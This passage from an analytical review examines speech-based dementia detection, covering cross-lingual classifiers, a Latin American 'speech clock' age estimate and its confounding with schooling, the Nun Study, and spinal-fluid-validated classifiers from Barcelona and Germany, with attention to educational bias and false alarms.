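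*Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) trained the TAUKADIAL classifiers on both languages together, and TAUKADIAL was not designed to test transfer between them. The best classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates for healthy and impaired people, was only 59%, with similar results in English and Chinese. *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (2025) reports about 57% for a general-purpose audio model given only written instructions. Mild impairment is hard to detect in any language, and these results are so close to guessing that moving between languages could lower accuracy only slightly. The Chinese speakers needed at least six years of education to take part.

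### Larger models and pooled data

Larger language models may transfer more from words than the Chilean study suggests. Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection*, tested neural networks on languages left out of training. Simple classifiers were 60% to 66% accurate using only sound and 65% to 72% accurate using only text. A more elaborate system that combined the two reached 87%. Much of the improvement came from adversarial training to hide the speaker's language, without which accuracy fell to 75%.

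In these results, unlike the Chilean ones, text did better than sound, and combining the two helped. But they don't directly test timing, because the networks learned their own features from the sound. The paper doesn't report false alarm rates by language. In Sheffield and Bradford, word-based classifiers were more accurate than sound-based ones overall but more biased against multilingual speakers.

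Some claims of transfer between languages rest on weak comparisons. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports F1 scores of 76% for English, 71% for Arabic, 61% for Hindi and 96% for Chinese for a text classifier tested on languages it hadn't trained on. The Arabic and Hindi texts were translations of Pitt transcripts, so they don't show how Arabic or Hindi speakers with dementia talk. The Chinese data had no healthy speakers, so a program that labeled everyone a patient would have scored 100%. If the F1 scores are for the patient class, as is usual, the same program would have scored about 72% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi, at least as high as the trained classifier.

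Pooling languages during training doesn't reliably help either. Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog (2025), in *MultiConAD*, used only text, so they did not test timing. In classifiers trained to separate Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing, pooling raised the best accuracy for Chinese from 83% to 86%, lowered it for English from 81% to 77%, and made no difference for Spanish. When they added MCI as a third class, the classifier trained only on Spanish labelled 78% of impaired Spanish speakers as healthy. Pooling reduced this to 63% but raised the corresponding English rate from 37% to 48%. Most of the Spanish speakers were reading a set passage, as in PREPARE, so their words contained few clues to impairment.

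About half of the English training examples that MultiConAD labels as Alzheimer's disease come from a long-term study of Wisconsin high school graduates that recorded no dementia diagnoses. Shakeri and colleagues labeled these people by how many words they produced in fluency tests, with cutoffs of 12 to 16 words depending on age. A healthy graduate who named 11 animals could therefore appear in the training data as having Alzheimer's disease.

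## A speech-based age estimate and social disadvantage

The Chilean classifier study could show little about people who left school early, because matching had removed most of them. Several of the same researchers have since studied a much larger group of Spanish speakers, using speech to estimate age as well as to compare diagnoses. In *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026) found that people whose estimated age was higher than their real age had tended to live in worse social conditions. Hardship may age the brain in ways that affect speech. But having little schooling could also affect speech in ways that raise the model's age estimate, even if the brain has not aged faster.

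### How the speech clock works

The team recorded 2,928 people in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Of these, 1,504 were healthy, 1,068 had Alzheimer's disease and 24 had MCI. The other 332 had frontotemporal dementia or related diseases, which first affect behaviour, movement or language. Each person described a short animated film, did two letter fluency and two category fluency tasks, and retold a story immediately and again 20 to 30 minutes later.

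Software computed more than 700 features, which the team condensed into seven scores. These covered timing, pitch, emotional content, word frequency, how concrete and how precise the words were, and "verbosity", which combined noun counts, pronoun use and word variety. The team then trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict age from these scores. A person's speech age gap is the predicted age minus the real age, so a 60-year-old with a predicted age of 68 has a gap of +8.

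Age-prediction models tend to guess too high for young people and too low for old people, so the team removed the part of the gap between predicted and real age that depended on real age. This raised the correlation between predicted and real age from 0.44 to 0.74, but much of that increase comes from using people's real ages in the correction. The team did not apply the same kind of correction to its brain-scan models because it can inflate apparent performance.

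The clock is not accurate enough to estimate a person's age. Its average error was 9.0 years, and its root mean square error was 11.1 years, compared with 10.8 from guessing the sample's average age for everyone. The paper also reports that the model explained 44% of the variation in age, which is hard to reconcile with an error that large unless ages varied much more than they did in this sample. The gap between estimated and actual age is better understood as a general score for how someone speaks, expressed in years.

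As a general score, the speech-based age estimate separated patients from healthy people. The differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.67 to 0.88, depending on the patient group, with the largest gaps among people whose dementia mainly affected language. The table shows how the gap correlated with other measures.

| Measure | Everyone | Healthy people only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain age gap, from two kinds of scan | 0.53 | 0.47 |
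| Biological ageing, from three DNA-based measures | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| p-tau217, an Alzheimer's protein in the blood | 0.21 | No clear link |
| Naming and story recall scores | −0.38 | −0.31 |
| Scores on less verbal tests | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| Favourable social conditions | −0.22 | −0.28 |

The correlation with naming and story recall is partly circular, because some of the speech features came from retellings of what appears to be the same story. The brain scans are stronger evidence because they don't involve speaking.

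A caption in Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* describes the tool as predicting people's age "and, by extension, their risk of dementia". The study can't support that, because the team compared people at a single point in time and didn't follow them to see who developed dementia.

### Two explanations for the link with disadvantage

The social score combined 319 questionnaire items about education, food, money, possessions, health care, child labour, childhood experiences, trauma, relationships and perceived social position. It correlated only modestly with the speech age gap, but could still affect whom a clinic flags. A clinic might, for example, flag anyone whose gap was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the healthy average. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would flag about 10% of healthy people who were one standard deviation worse off than average,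 and about 3% of those one standard deviation better off.

Hernandez and colleagues favour the explanation that hardship ages the body and brain. Poor nutrition, untreated high blood pressure and chronic stress could damage the brain over a lifetime, which could make speech slower and less precise. The correlations with brain scans and DNA support part of this account, because they suggest that the speech gap reflects something biological even in healthy people. But they don't show that hardship affects speech through its effects on the brain.

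If it ran entirely through brain ageing, the correlations should roughly satisfy

*r*(hardship, speech) = *r*(hardship, brain) × *r*(brain, speech).

For healthy people, that gives 0.28 = *r*(hardship, brain) × 0.47, so hardship would need a correlation of about 0.60 with the brain age gap. That would be unusually strong, although errors in measuring brain age would lower the required correlation. The paper doesn't report the actual correlation.

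The other explanation starts from the training data. Older Latin Americans generally had less schooling than younger ones, so a model that has to guess age can do better by picking up traces of schooling. If schooling were its only clue, its best guess would change for each extra year of school by

*ρ* × *σ*(age) / *σ*(schooling),

where *ρ* is the correlation between age and schooling and each *σ* is a standard deviation. With invented but plausible values of −0.3, 11 years and 5 years, the guess falls by 0.66 years for each year of school. Of two healthy 60-year-olds, the one with 4 years of schooling would seem about eight years older than the one with 16. Correcting for real age wouldn't help, because both are 60. The actual effect should be smaller, since speech reveals schooling only imperfectly and the clock has other clues.

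Less schooling can also directly make a person's speech resemble that of someone older. In the Italian norms, one year less of schooling raised the rate of dropped thoughts and unclear references about as much as three more years of age. The clock doesn't use that measure, but its two most important categories were timing and verbosity. Healthy people with less schooling tend to speak more slowly and say less.

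Most of the paper's controls test whether the gap differs between diagnoses. The gap still differed after the team adjusted for age, sex, country and education, and then for other illnesses and the number of languages spoken. It also differed when the team matched patients and healthy people for age, sex and education, and when it tested the clock on a country left out of training. Schooling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between patients and healthy people. These controls don't test the link with disadvantage, which the team reports as a simple correlation, without adjusting for schooling. Education is also part of the social score, so some of the correlation may be a correlation with education.

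One of the paper's checks supports the schooling explanation. Of all the background traits the team examined, education had the largest effect on the speech features, while age had consistently small effects, which is awkward for a measure of ageing. The blood test results also weakly support this explanation. The link with disadvantage was stronger in healthy people than in people with Alzheimer's disease (−0.28 against −0.13), but the speech gap had no clear relationship with p-tau217 in healthy people. Early Alzheimer's disease is therefore unlikely to explain their older-seeming speech, though damaged blood vessels could.

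Both explanations could be partly right. The team could separate them better with data it already has, by fitting this equation to the healthy participants:

speech age gap = *a* + *b* × brain age gap + *c* × years of schooling + error.

If *c* is close to zero, people with equally aged brains sound equally old whatever their schooling. If *c* is clearly negative, the clock makes people with less schooling seem older than their brain scans suggest. The test works because a scan doesn't require anyone to talk, read or understand an examiner. However, a scan measures brain ageing with some error, and *c* could partly reflect ageing that the scan misses.

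Adolfo García, a co-author of the paper, told Live Science that scans and blood tests are expensive, invasive or hard to repeat, and that speech overcomes these limitations. This is a good reason to use speech for screening, but scans and blood tests are still needed to identify the people for whom a speech test gives the wrong result.

### The Nun Study

The Nun Study compared people's early language with the condition of their brains after death, an unusually independent measure. According to *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer’s disease from spontaneous speech in German*, which reviews this research in its introduction, the study began between 1991 and 1993 with 678 American nuns aged 75 to 102. Researchers gave them regular cognitive tests and carried out about 600 autopsies.

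Many of the nuns had written short autobiographies when they joined their convents. In 1996, David Snowdon and colleagues analysed those of 93 women, written at an average age of 22, for grammatical complexity and idea density (the number of ideas per ten words). Women whose autobiographies had low idea density did worse on cognitive tests about 58 years later. Fourteen of the women had died by then, and autopsies confirmed Alzheimer's disease in all of those with low idea density and none of those with high idea density. Fourteen is a tiny sample, but later research on the wider cohort also linked early language to impairment and brain disease.

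The nuns had similar housing, food, income and medical care throughout their adult lives, and they didn't smoke or have children, so differences in adult hardship can't easily explain the result. A biased test can't easily explain it either, since plaques and tangles in the brain don't depend on how well someone answers questions.

The study is less informative about education. Most of the nuns had college degrees and had worked as teachers, so it can't show how four years of schooling affects language or the brain. The women also had different childhoods. A young woman's idea density could reflect her schools, her parents' conversation, her early health or inherited differences in brain development, and any of these might also affect her risk of dementia. The disease may even have already begun to affect her writing, though that would be very early. Although the autobiographies show that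 language can predict later disease, they don't show that more schooling would have prevented it.

The result also complicates any test based on a single recording. A woman of 80 who speaks with low idea density may have written that way at 22, and she may have a higher risk of dementia without having declined at all. Similarly, an older-seeming speech profile in Peru or Colombia could be a lifelong trait that goes with an older-looking brain, rather than evidence that the person's speech or brain has aged quickly. Repeated recordings would help distinguish these cases.

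### Spinal fluid as the label

For living patients, measuring proteins in spinal fluid is a similar check. König and colleagues used it to test their speech score, and two other studies from 2026 used protein tests in different ways.

In *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, Blazquez-Folch, Calm and colleagues (2026) analysed about three minutes of Spanish speech from each of 2,320 patients at a memory clinic in Barcelona. The patients described the Cookie Theft picture, named animals for a minute and recounted a pleasant recent experience. Of these patients, 249 were worried about their memory but scored normally on tests, 1,209 had MCI and 862 had dementia.

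The team trained some classifiers to reproduce clinical diagnoses and others to predict protein results in 236 patients with MCI who had had a spinal tap. The results were for amyloid, phosphorylated tau (a form typical of Alzheimer's disease) and total tau, which rises when nerve cells are damaged. The table compares the speech classifiers with the approximate AUCs that schooling or age alone would give, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

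| What the classifier had to separate | Schooling alone | Age alone | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory worries from Alzheimer's dementia | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Memory worries from MCI | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Normal from abnormal amyloid, in MCI | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Normal from abnormal phosphorylated tau, in MCI | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Normal from abnormal total tau, in MCI | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

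The people with memory worries averaged 12.4 years of schooling and those with Alzheimer's dementia 7.4, a gap more than twice as wide as in the Pitt corpus. The paper describes its participants as matched for age, sex and education, but this matching was between the training and test sets, not between the diagnostic groups. Patients with normal and abnormal amyloid, however, averaged 8.7 and 8.3 years, so recognising signs of little schooling could barely help a classifier trained to predict amyloid status.

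The speech classifier could still gain from recognising signs of age. Patients with abnormal amyloid were 6.5 years older than the others, and age alone would have separated the two groups about as well as speech did. But speech reveals age only roughly. If a speech score had the same 0.44 correlation with age as the speech clock had before correction, the age difference alone would give an AUC of about 0.61. That leaves room for speech to carry some information about disease, but not much. The results are also imprecise, because a fifth of 236 patients is only about 47 people, which gives each AUC a margin of roughly ±0.15.

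At the reported thresholds, the amyloid classifier flagged half of the patients with normal amyloid. The classifier for phosphorylated tau flagged 97% of patients with abnormal levels but also 61% of those with normal ones. A simple model using the MMSE, age, sex and schooling did slightly better than speech for amyloid (0.76) and worse for total tau (0.64).

Blazquez-Folch and colleagues tested for educational bias by comparing the average schooling of misclassified people with that of the whole sample. They found a significant difference for only one classifier, which separated memory worries from any impairment, the task closest to ordinary screening. They treat the results as support for the models' fairness, but an average over all errors can hide the pattern that matters most. As in the invented MMSE example, highly educated people can account for most of the errors even when nearly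 all the false alarms are among people with little schooling.

The German study had only 44 participants, but it matched its groups more closely. Its 22 patients and 22 healthy volunteers had almost the same average age and level of education and the same number of men and women. Protein tests found an abnormal amyloid ratio in 20 of the 22 patients, which supported their diagnoses, and most of the patients had only MCI. The 91% accuracy means that about 40 of the 44 people were classified correctly, with a confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. This accuracy is probably a little too high, because the team chose its seven language measures by combining results from all five rounds of testing and then tested classifiers on the same people.

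The paper reports no protein results for the healthy volunteers. About a fifth of the healthy Americans in White and colleagues' research had raised amyloid, so a few of the German volunteers may have too. The classifier therefore learned to separate people with symptoms and abnormal proteins from people without symptoms. Matching the groups made this harder, but the result doesn't show that speech can detect the proteins.

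Protein results make better labels than test scores in one respect, because a spinal fluid result doesn't depend on whether the patient can repeatedly subtract seven. But the classifier still works from speech, and because of cognitive reserve, two people with the same protein results may speak very differently. Healthy people with little schooling would still tend to say less, which would cause false alarms even if every diagnosis were correct.

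The choice of participants can also reintroduce the test's bias. In Barcelona, the patients with protein results had already been diagnosed with MCI, partly because they had scored below norms adjusted for age and education. The group left out people with abnormal proteins who passed those tests, and healthy people who had never worried about their memory. A spinal tap is invasive, so the patients who have one may also differ from those who refuse.

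A classifier trained on accurate labels could learn that a short description from someone with little schooling is not a warning sign, if the training data included enough people with little schooling and normal amyloid. The Barcelona clinic is better placed than most to try this because many of its patients had very little schooling. But if schooling follows a bell curve, only about 15 of the 112 patients with normal amyloid had four years or less. A test set with a fifth of the patients would include about three of them, far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.
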